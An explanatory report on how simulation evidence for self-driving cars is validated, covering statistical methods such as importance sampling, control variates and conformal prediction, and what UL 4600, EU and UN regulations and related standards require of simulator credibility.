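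### Testing whether simulated traffic is realistic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public benchmark for simulated road users. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that these road users have to respond to anything the automated car might do, and defined realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, including bad driving.

Entrants simulate possible continuations of recorded scenes, and the benchmark estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is among them. If a recorded driver slowed to 5 m/s, and 8 of 32 continuations show about that speed, the estimated likelihood is 0.25. If all 32 continuations show 7 m/s, it is close to zero, even if 7 m/s is a perfectly sensible speed. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average over three groups of measures:

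- motion, such as speed, acceleration and turning
- interaction, which covers collisions, the distance to the nearest object and the time to a collision
- position on the map, including whether anyone leaves the road

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with far fewer parameters than learned models, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test set of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023) reports 0.4697 for a learned model. The scores come from different editions of the challenge, so they don't show that SUMO is more realistic than the learned model.

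Scores of this kind cannot be converted into an error in the estimated crash rate. Recorded scenes contain very few collisions, so a simulator in which nobody ever crashes can score well on the collision measure. Montali and colleagues also left traffic-light states for later work, although running red lights is an important cause of crashes.

NeuralNDE, a traffic model learned from recorded vehicle paths, has to meet a test closer to what is needed to estimate crash risk. As Xia and colleagues summarise it, the simulated traffic should match real driving in the rate, type and severity of crashes and in near misses, as well as in speed, following distance and yielding. The model's developers reported in 2023 that it did so for urban traffic. However, parts of the model adjust the generated conflicts so that crashes occur about as often as in reality, so the agreement on crash rates is partly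 a result of tuning. A match on a street whose data were not used in the tuning would be stronger evidence. Even that match would only cover how people react to one another, and an automated car that brakes for a shadow may provoke reactions that are not in the recordings.

### Importance sampling

Even with correct frequencies and realistic road users, a simulator that reproduces ordinary driving spends nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test:

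crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × cᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation in run i, p is its probability on the road, q is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one in 10,000 pedestrian encounters is close, that the car crashes in 20% of the close encounters, and that it never crashes in the others. The true crash probability is 2 in 100,000. If engineers sample encounters as they occur on the road, they need about 4.8 million runs to estimate it to within 20%. If they instead make half of the runs close encounters, each close run gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they see about 1,000 crashes, and the weighted estimate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, which is the correct 2 in 100,000. About 860 runs then give the same precision.

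The method is this efficient only if the engineers know which encounters are likely to cause crashes. A run with an ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so a single crash in one would add about 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the previous total. The engineers could tell from such a jump that they had misjudged the danger. If they had sampled only close encounters, they would have missed this crash, and the estimate would have looked precise but been far too low.

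The weights also depend on the assumed frequencies of events in real driving. If close encounters are twice as common as assumed, the true crash probability is twice the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs but does not correct errors in the exposure estimates or the simulator's braking model.

### Waymo's collision tests and reconstructed crashes

Developers can avoid estimating frequencies by comparing an automated car with a human driver in the same dangerous situations. Waymo uses NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who watches the conflict as it develops. Waymo explains that it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, but engineers can put the model in the same position as the automated car in a simulation.

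Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, which its researchers described in 2022, cover situations in which another road user causes a conflict and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo runs them in simulation, using sensor data from test tracks, public roads or a sensor simulator. The pass criterion is based partly on the reference driver, which is a higher standard than the average human driver because the average includes people who were drunk or distracted.

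In a 2021 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made a further 10% less severe. In the remaining cases, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind. In a 2022 follow-up on crashes started by another driver, the software avoided 75% and the reference driver avoided 62.5%.

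Road data since then show a similar pattern. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than it would expect from human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, although the published figures don't show which car was in front.

Avoiding old crashes is not the same as having a low crash rate:

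new crash rate = human crash rate × (1 − share avoided) + rate of new kinds of crash

If software avoided 75% of the fatal crashes that human drivers have, the remaining crashes of those kinds would cause 0.28 deaths per 100 million miles at the current US death rate. If the software also caused one death per 100 million miles in ways that human drivers do not, for instance by braking hard for no reason, it would kill more people overall than human drivers do. Reconstructions start from crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot reveal these new kinds of crashes.

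### Paired estimates

Instead of calculating the rate from its inputs, developers can measure it on the road and use simulation to make the measurement more precise, as Luo and colleagues did with reconstructed drives. Their technique, which statisticians call control variates, uses n paired drives and k extra simulated ones to correct the real average:

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average of the k extra drives − simulated average of the n paired drives)

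If the paired drives happen to be easier than usual, the simulated results will reflect this, and the correction moves the estimate towards what an ordinary set of drives would have given. The coefficient β is larger when real and simulated results are closely correlated, and it also compensates for a simulator whose results are always off by the same multiple.

One test by Luo and colleagues measured the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. The 138 real drives averaged 10.6 m, and adding 781 simulated drives lowered the estimate to 9.6 m. The simulated versions of the real drives must therefore have had a larger average distance than the extra simulated drives. Lowering the estimate is right if both sets of drives are random samples of the same driving. If someone had chosen the extra drives because they looked dangerous, that choice alone would have lowered the estimate.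 Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose, and suggest that importance sampling might correct for this.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results. With n paired runs and k extra simulated runs, the method multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ² × k/(n + k). The table shows the effect of adding 100,000 simulated runs to 1,000 paired ones.

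| Correlation ρ | Real runs that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 5,050 |
| 0.8 | about 2,700 |
| 0.5 | about 1,330 |
| 0.07 | about 1,005 |

Even an unlimited number of simulated runs could not raise the figure for ρ = 0.8 above about 2,800. The correlation for the closest distance was 0.995. The simulator had reconstructed the same drives with the same driving software, so the other cars were presumably in almost the same places in simulation as in reality. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands in reality and in simulation. They used 50 of their 200 paired runs to train a function that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% overall, because those 50 runs could no longer count towards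 the estimate.

Crashes are harder to handle than distances because they are rare, yes-or-no events. Suppose that 0.1% of real runs end in a crash, and that the simulator flags half of those and 0.2% of the others. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then only about 0.32. With 1,000 paired runs and 100,000 extra simulated ones, the gain is worth about 110 real runs. In 100,000 runs, the simulator would flag about 50 that crash and 200 that don't, so most of its flags are false alarms. Catching every crash at the same false alarm rate would raise the gain to about 490 runs. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% while still missing half of the crashes would raise it to about 700. A developer looking for faults can tolerate false alarms, but they remove most of the simulator's value for estimating crash risk.

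The engineers may be unable to measure the correlation. At a failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 real runs contain no failure. All the real results are then identical, so β is zero and the formulas give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. To estimate the failure rate directly, the engineers have to return to the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. They can instead apply control variates to near misses or braking distances, for which real runs provide enough data, but they then need separate evidence of how these relate to crashes.

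### Conformal prediction

For a single verdict, the developer needs a limit on how far the simulator may be wrong in the next case. Conformal prediction derives one from paired runs without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Engineers calculate the difference between the real and simulated stopping distance in each of n paired runs and sort the differences. To limit the chance of a larger difference to α, they take the value at this position, counting from the smallest:

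position = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

This reasoning assumes only that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The chance that the new difference between simulation and reality exceeds all n earlier ones is then at most 1 in n + 1. In the 20 braking tests, the real car never needed more than 0.8 m extra, so the chance that the next stop needs more is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The developer can subtract 0.8 m from the simulated margin and expect the real margin to be no smaller than that in at least 95% of such stops.

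From the same 20 tests, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of stops would exceed 0.8 m. Both figures are correct, but the 4.8% is an average over all the sets of 20 tests they might have run, including sets that happen to contain only easy stops. The 14% allows for the possibility that their set was one of those. For a safety case, the more cautious figure is usually the better one to report.

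Exchangeability fails when the new case differs systematically from the old ones. Dry-road tests give no evidence about wet roads, and tests on new tyres give little about worn ones. Exchangeability also fails when engineers choose cases by their simulated result. If they simulate 1,000 pedestrian positions and apply the 0.8 m limit to the ten closest passes, they may have picked the cases where the simulator is most optimistic. If only the proportions of conditions change, such as the share of wet roads, engineers can weight the old runs as in importance sampling, provided the tests included some wet roads.

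The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If 91% of stops are on dry roads and the limit holds for 99% of those, it can fail for 45% of stops on wet roads and still hold for 95% of stops overall. Engineers can set a separate limit for wet roads, but they need enough paired runs there, because n runs cannot support a failure chance below 1/(n + 1). A failure chance of one in a million would require braking the real car at least 999,999 times.

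## What UL 4600 and the regulations require of simulation evidence

No developer will run 999,999 braking tests on a real car, so every safety case relies on a weaker guarantee about the simulator, and someone has to judge whether that guarantee is good enough. Standards and regulations specify what the developer must document and who reviews it, but they mostly let the developer decide how large the simulator's error may be.

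### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, including self-driving cars, farm and mining machines, and small drones. It specifies the topics that a safety case must address. According to its publisher, UL, the standard doesn't define pass or fail criteria, set an acceptable level of risk or require any particular technology. A developer therefore can't meet it by running a prescribed set of simulations.

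Several topics on UL's list concern simulation. The safety case has to address the risk that simulation models are inaccurate or incomplete, the qualification of tools that produce evidence, the validation of simulators, and the use of feedback from the field. The table applies the list to the pedestrian test.

| Topic | Question about the pedestrian test | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
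| Tool qualification | Could a fault in the simulator or the scoring script turn a collision into a pass? | Which checks of the tools are sufficient |
| Testing and validation | Does the simulated car stop where the real one does? | The acceptable difference, such as 0.8 m |
| Data integrity | Is the friction value in the simulator the one that engineers measured? | How to protect and trace the data |
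| Life cycle | Does the result still hold after a change of tyres? | Which changes require new tests |
| Metrics | Do cars in service stop as the simulator predicted? | What to measure, and which value triggers a review |

The last row covers field data that can overturn a simulated result. For this, the standard uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the real car needs at most 0.8 m more to stop than the simulated one in 95% of emergency stops. Engineers can replay 400 recorded stops in the simulator and count how many exceed the limit. If the claim is true, they should find about 20 at most, so 40 would contradict it. The indicator covers only occasions when the car braked, so it leaves out cases where the car did not brake because it never detected a pedestrian.

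UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company as the developers. According to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team examine its technical substance. The assessor should therefore notice if nobody recorded the source of the friction value, but is less likely to notice if the engineers measured friction on an unusually rough track.

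The developer doesn't have to disclose the safety case to the public or any third party. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains. A city that receives the report would learn that the developer addressed simulator validation, but not, for example, that the developer compared the simulator with real driving only on dry roads.

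### The EU regulation of 2022

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules. In 2021, UNECE presented the New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving, which combines five sources of evidence: virtual tests, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The method is based on the assumption that no single source is sufficient. Simulation can cover many scenarios, while track and road tests show whether its results hold for a physical car.

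The EU put a similar approach into law in August 2022. Under type approval, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs this process for fully automated vehicles and devotes a separate part to the credibility of virtual tools. The manufacturer has to provide evidence of that credibility in a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as it uses the simulation.

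| What the manufacturer has to show | Example from the pedestrian test |
|---|---|
| It has stored every version of the tools that produced approval data and can trace each result to a version | The 1.3 m margin leads back to one version of the brake model |
| The people who validate the simulator and those who use it are competent | Training records for both teams |
| It has documented the data used for validation, their quality and the calibration method | Friction measurements and recordings of track stops |
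| The tool has a defined scope, with reasons for its assumptions and for the accepted difference from reality | Dry roads, with a tolerance of 0.8 m |
| The code is correct, numerical errors are small, and engineers have searched for inputs that cause unrealistic behaviour | Halving the time step changes the stopping distance by 1 cm |
| It knows which parameters affect the result most | Brake delay and deceleration |
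| The simulator agrees with reality on the chosen measures | Comparisons of speed, braking onset and stopping distance |
| It has estimated the uncertainty of the inputs, parameters and model structure and carried it through to the result | A range for the margin instead of a single value |

The manufacturer also has to add safety margins that depend on the uncertainty, but the regulation gives no formula for them and no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer sets that limit and has to justify it for the objective of the test. If the simulation shows a clearance of 1.3 m, a limit of 0.8 m is defensible, but a limit of 1.5 m is not, because it would allow an error large enough to hide a collision.

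The scrutiny a model needs depends on how seriously an error could harm people and how strongly the simulated results influence the ADS. Industry frameworks such as Bosch's rate models on nearly the same two factors. The regulation sorts models into those that need a full credibility assessment, those that don't, and those for which the assessor decides.

Two gaps in these requirements matter for the errors discussed earlier. First, a manufacturer need only validate "one or more" of the subsystem models, the vehicle model, the sensor model and the integrated system. It could therefore show that its detection, brake and tyre models are each accurate without testing them together, although three acceptable errors can combine to use up the whole margin. Second, the manufacturer must document its calibration and its validation data, but the rules do not require the two sets of data to be separate.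 Engineers could tune the simulated brakes to 20 track stops and then present the same 20 stops as validation, although an attentive assessor could notice this from the documentation.

### Who checks the evidence in the EU

The type-approval authority, or a technical service that works for it, reviews the handbook and can choose to run physical tests of the complete simulation set-up. The assessors must be competent in functional safety and in the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise without any fault. The regulation doesn't specifically require expertise in simulation or statistics.

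One sentence about the manufacturer's staff is ambiguous. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on their expertise "with that of the manufacturer", which literally means that the authority has to form its own opinion. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, which suggests that the drafters meant the opposite, that the authority should not overrule the manufacturer on this point.

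Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the ODD. The test targets include a stationary pedestrian dummy, a pedestrian dummy that crosses the lane at 5 km/h and a cyclist dummy that crosses at 15 km/h. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape. It could also use these tests to check the simulator, by asking the manufacturer to submit a simulated stopping distance before each run. Because the authority chooses the cases, the manufacturer could not limit the comparison to those where its simulator performs best.

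The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control even in conditions that nobody tests physically. Simulation is most important as evidence for these conditions, but the authority also has the least data to compare it with.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. Once a year, it must also show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. For a small fleet, this annual check is a weak test of simulated crash rates. If a simulation predicted one pedestrian injury per 10 million km and the true rate were three times as high, a fleet driving 2 million km a year would still have a 55% chance of having no such injury to report that year.

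*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but left the part on credibility unchanged. Its main purpose was to allow large-scale approval of automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. Valet parking is also an easier case for a braking simulator, because errors in the delay and deceleration add less to the stopping distance at its maximum speed of 30 km/h than at 50 km/h. But the rules require the parking system to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, so even a small simulation error can change whether the system passes.

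The JRC, the EU's Joint Research Centre, has written an interpretation guide with an appendix on assessing virtual tools.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Work on the credibility provisions goes back at least to July 2024, when the drafting group received a proposal to turn the UN safety guidelines into binding rules for virtual testing, according to *ADS* (2024) from GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle regulation documents.

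The new rules require evidence from virtual, track and real-world tests, which the manufacturer brings together in a safety case. The credibility criteria that UN News calls strict mainly concern what manufacturers have to document. Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, sets out the duties in the draft GTR:

- describe each set of simulation tools, its scope, limitations and assumptions, and the sources of uncertainty
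- estimate the numerical errors
- review the validation tests and explain any differences between simulated and real results
- provide a traceable chain of evidence from the simulation to the safety claim

London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, so his view that the rules make simulation mandatory suits his employer, but his list of duties agrees with other accounts. A last-minute amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed a separate paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

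London also reports that the draft calls for quality in proportion to the risk and mandates no level of fidelity. This fits the general approach of the rules, which rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

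The assessor verifies that virtual, track and real-world tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case, and the manufacturer has to explain the metrics and targets it used. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Coverage is the degree to which the scenarios include the driving situations needed to check the requirements, so it doesn't measure how accurate the simulation is. A developer could simulate 10,000 stops on wet roads and report good coverage of rain, even if it had compared the simulator with a real car only on dry roads. An assessor can prevent this by counting a simulated scenario as covered only if it lies within the simulator's validated range.

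Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft GTR, authorities evaluate whether test environments and evidence are suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 under which confirmatory tests may use simulation within the scope and capability of the tools. Other guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows the assessor to request new variations of a scenario, as long as they are reasonable and compatible with the tools' limitations. For the pedestrian test, an assessor could ask for a different walking speed or starting position. If the simulator is valid only on dry roads, the assessor would have to request a track test to evaluate performance on wet ones.

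The two sets of rules take effect in different ways.

| Rules | Who reviews the simulation evidence | When they take effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The type-approval authority or its technical service | In force since September 2022 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The approval authority | Around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object |
| GTR No. 26 | Whoever national law designates | When a country writes it into national law |

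Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave around early August as the expected date for Regulation No. 185 to enter into force. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft and gives the parties six months to object. Countries that object, or announce that they don't intend to apply it yet, will not be bound by it when it enters into force.

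The GTR has no common starting date. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin incorporating all or parts of a GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot must tell the forum why. China has said that its regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, so the same simulation evidence may satisfy one country and not another. Workshops on how to apply both sets of rules began on 15 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

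Similar requirements already apply to some cars that people drive themselves. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that help a driver steer and brake, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

### Euro NCAP and the ISO standards

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, also accepts virtual tests. It first qualifies the manufacturer's model against physical tests and then uses simulation for further cases. Because it runs the same defined tests on every car, it can specify the comparison between simulated and physical results more closely than an approval authority that must cover many kinds of ODD.

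Its virtual tests allow idealised perception, in which the simulated car receives the correct positions of other road users, so they provide evidence about braking but not detection. Evidence about detection has to come from the physical tests, which cover only a few situations.

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) add methods for deciding what to test:

- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur although nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognise a person behind a pushchair. It gives developers a reason to look for the unknown conditions in which this happens.
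- ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, from identifying them to judging the results.
- ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an ADS as a whole, and so on how simulation fits with other evidence.

None of these standards or regulations sets a numerical threshold that a simulator must meet. A developer can use ISO 21448 to identify dark clothing as a hazard worth testing, but must still show that the detector responds to simulated dark clothing as it does to real clothing.

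### Accuracy limits and learned simulators

The rules differ in how much they leave to the developer, but few fix a number and none has separate criteria for learned simulators.

| Document | Numerical limit on simulator error | Learned simulators |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | None, as the developer sets and defends its own | Subject to tool qualification like other simulators |
| EU regulation | None, as the manufacturer sets and justifies the threshold | Not mentioned, but the rules apply to any simulation model |
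| UN rules | None in the draft, according to London | No separate criteria in London's or Foretellix's accounts |
| Euro NCAP | Qualification against physical tests | No separate criteria |
| ISO 21448, ISO 34502 and ISO/TS 5083 | None | No separate criteria |

UL 4600 covers machine learning in the vehicle's own functions. The missing criteria concern a learned model used as a test tool.

The EU wrote its requirements with equations and parameters in mind, so it is not obvious how a world model would meet them. The table compares a conventional braking model with a world model that also predicts the car's motion.

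| EU requirement | Conventional braking model | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the modelling assumptions | Full deceleration begins after a fixed delay | The assumptions about braking are spread across the trained weights |
| Compare with exact solutions, if applicable | The formula for stopping distance | No formula exists for the next image |
| Identify the most critical parameters | Delay and friction | Engineers can vary the inputs, but single weights have no physical meaning |
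| Show that the validation data cover the intended use | Track stops at several speeds | Requires comparison with real emergency stops, which are rare in recorded driving |
| Make random models repeatable | Often repeatable without extra work | Requires the stored random seed and software that repeats each calculation exactly |

A manufacturer could meet several of these requirements by using a separate vehicle model for the car's motion, as NVIDIA does with OmniDreams, but validating the images would still be difficult. The EU's method of estimating the uncertainty in a model's structure is to compare different modelling approaches where possible, and this method is also weaker for world models that learned from the same recordings.

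Authorities have no agreed basis for accepting or rejecting a world model. Oefinger and colleagues propose an admissibility ladder that would be stricter than the current rules, because it admits a verdict only after engineers have measured how well simulated results predict real ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group on artificial intelligence plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, but the group's work so far concerns safety systems in vehicles that use AI.

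### Flexible or fixed criteria

The main argument for flexible criteria is that the accuracy a simulator needs depends on the decision. If a regulation required simulated stopping distances to be within 5% of the real ones, the allowed error at 50 km/h would be about 1 m. That would be adequate for the pedestrian at 22 m, where the margin is 1.3 m. It would be too loose at 21 m, where the margin is 0.3 m, and needlessly strict at 60 m, where an error of several metres would not change the outcome. A fixed limit also has to specify the measure and details such as when the recording starts, which affects the trajectory error.

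London also notes that a simulation's accuracy depends on how engineers configure it, which makes tools hard to compare, and he suspects that this is why the rules avoid a threshold. ASAM has a group working on common measures of simulation quality. There is also a wider preference for rules that state the result to achieve and leave the method open. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft GTR for this reason, although its argument concerns the regulation in general and not simulators in particular.

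The case for fixed criteria is that, without them, manufacturers set the threshold their own simulators must meet. Suppose two manufacturers have the same simulator, and their real cars need 1.2 m more to stop than the simulated ones. The first set a tolerance of 0.8 m, so it has to improve its simulator. The second set 1.5 m and reports a successful validation. An assessor who compares the 1.5 m tolerance with the 1.3 m margin should reject the second result for this test, but an assessor in another country may not make the comparison. Flexible rules therefore depend heavily on the assessors' skill, and manufacturers can choose where to apply when countries recognise one another's approvals. Without a common measure, authorities also can't easily learn from earlier approvals which simulators proved accurate.

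A UNECE workshop in autumn 2026 discussed virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations, with a British and European proposal based on Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop left several issues open, including credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities.

A regulation could also specify how to calculate the error limit and let its value vary. For example, a simulated pass could count only if the margin is larger than the greatest error in at least 59 independent matched tests under the same conditions. That would give 95% confidence that the error stays within the limit in at least 95% of such stops. A developer with a crude simulator could still use it for the pedestrian at 60 m but not for the one at 21 m, and two assessors with the same data would reach the same verdict. This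 would be expensive, as three speeds on two road surfaces would take 354 track tests. It would also suit braking much better than perception, because an authority can require 59 emergency stops in front of a dummy but can't require tests in which 59 real children run into the road.
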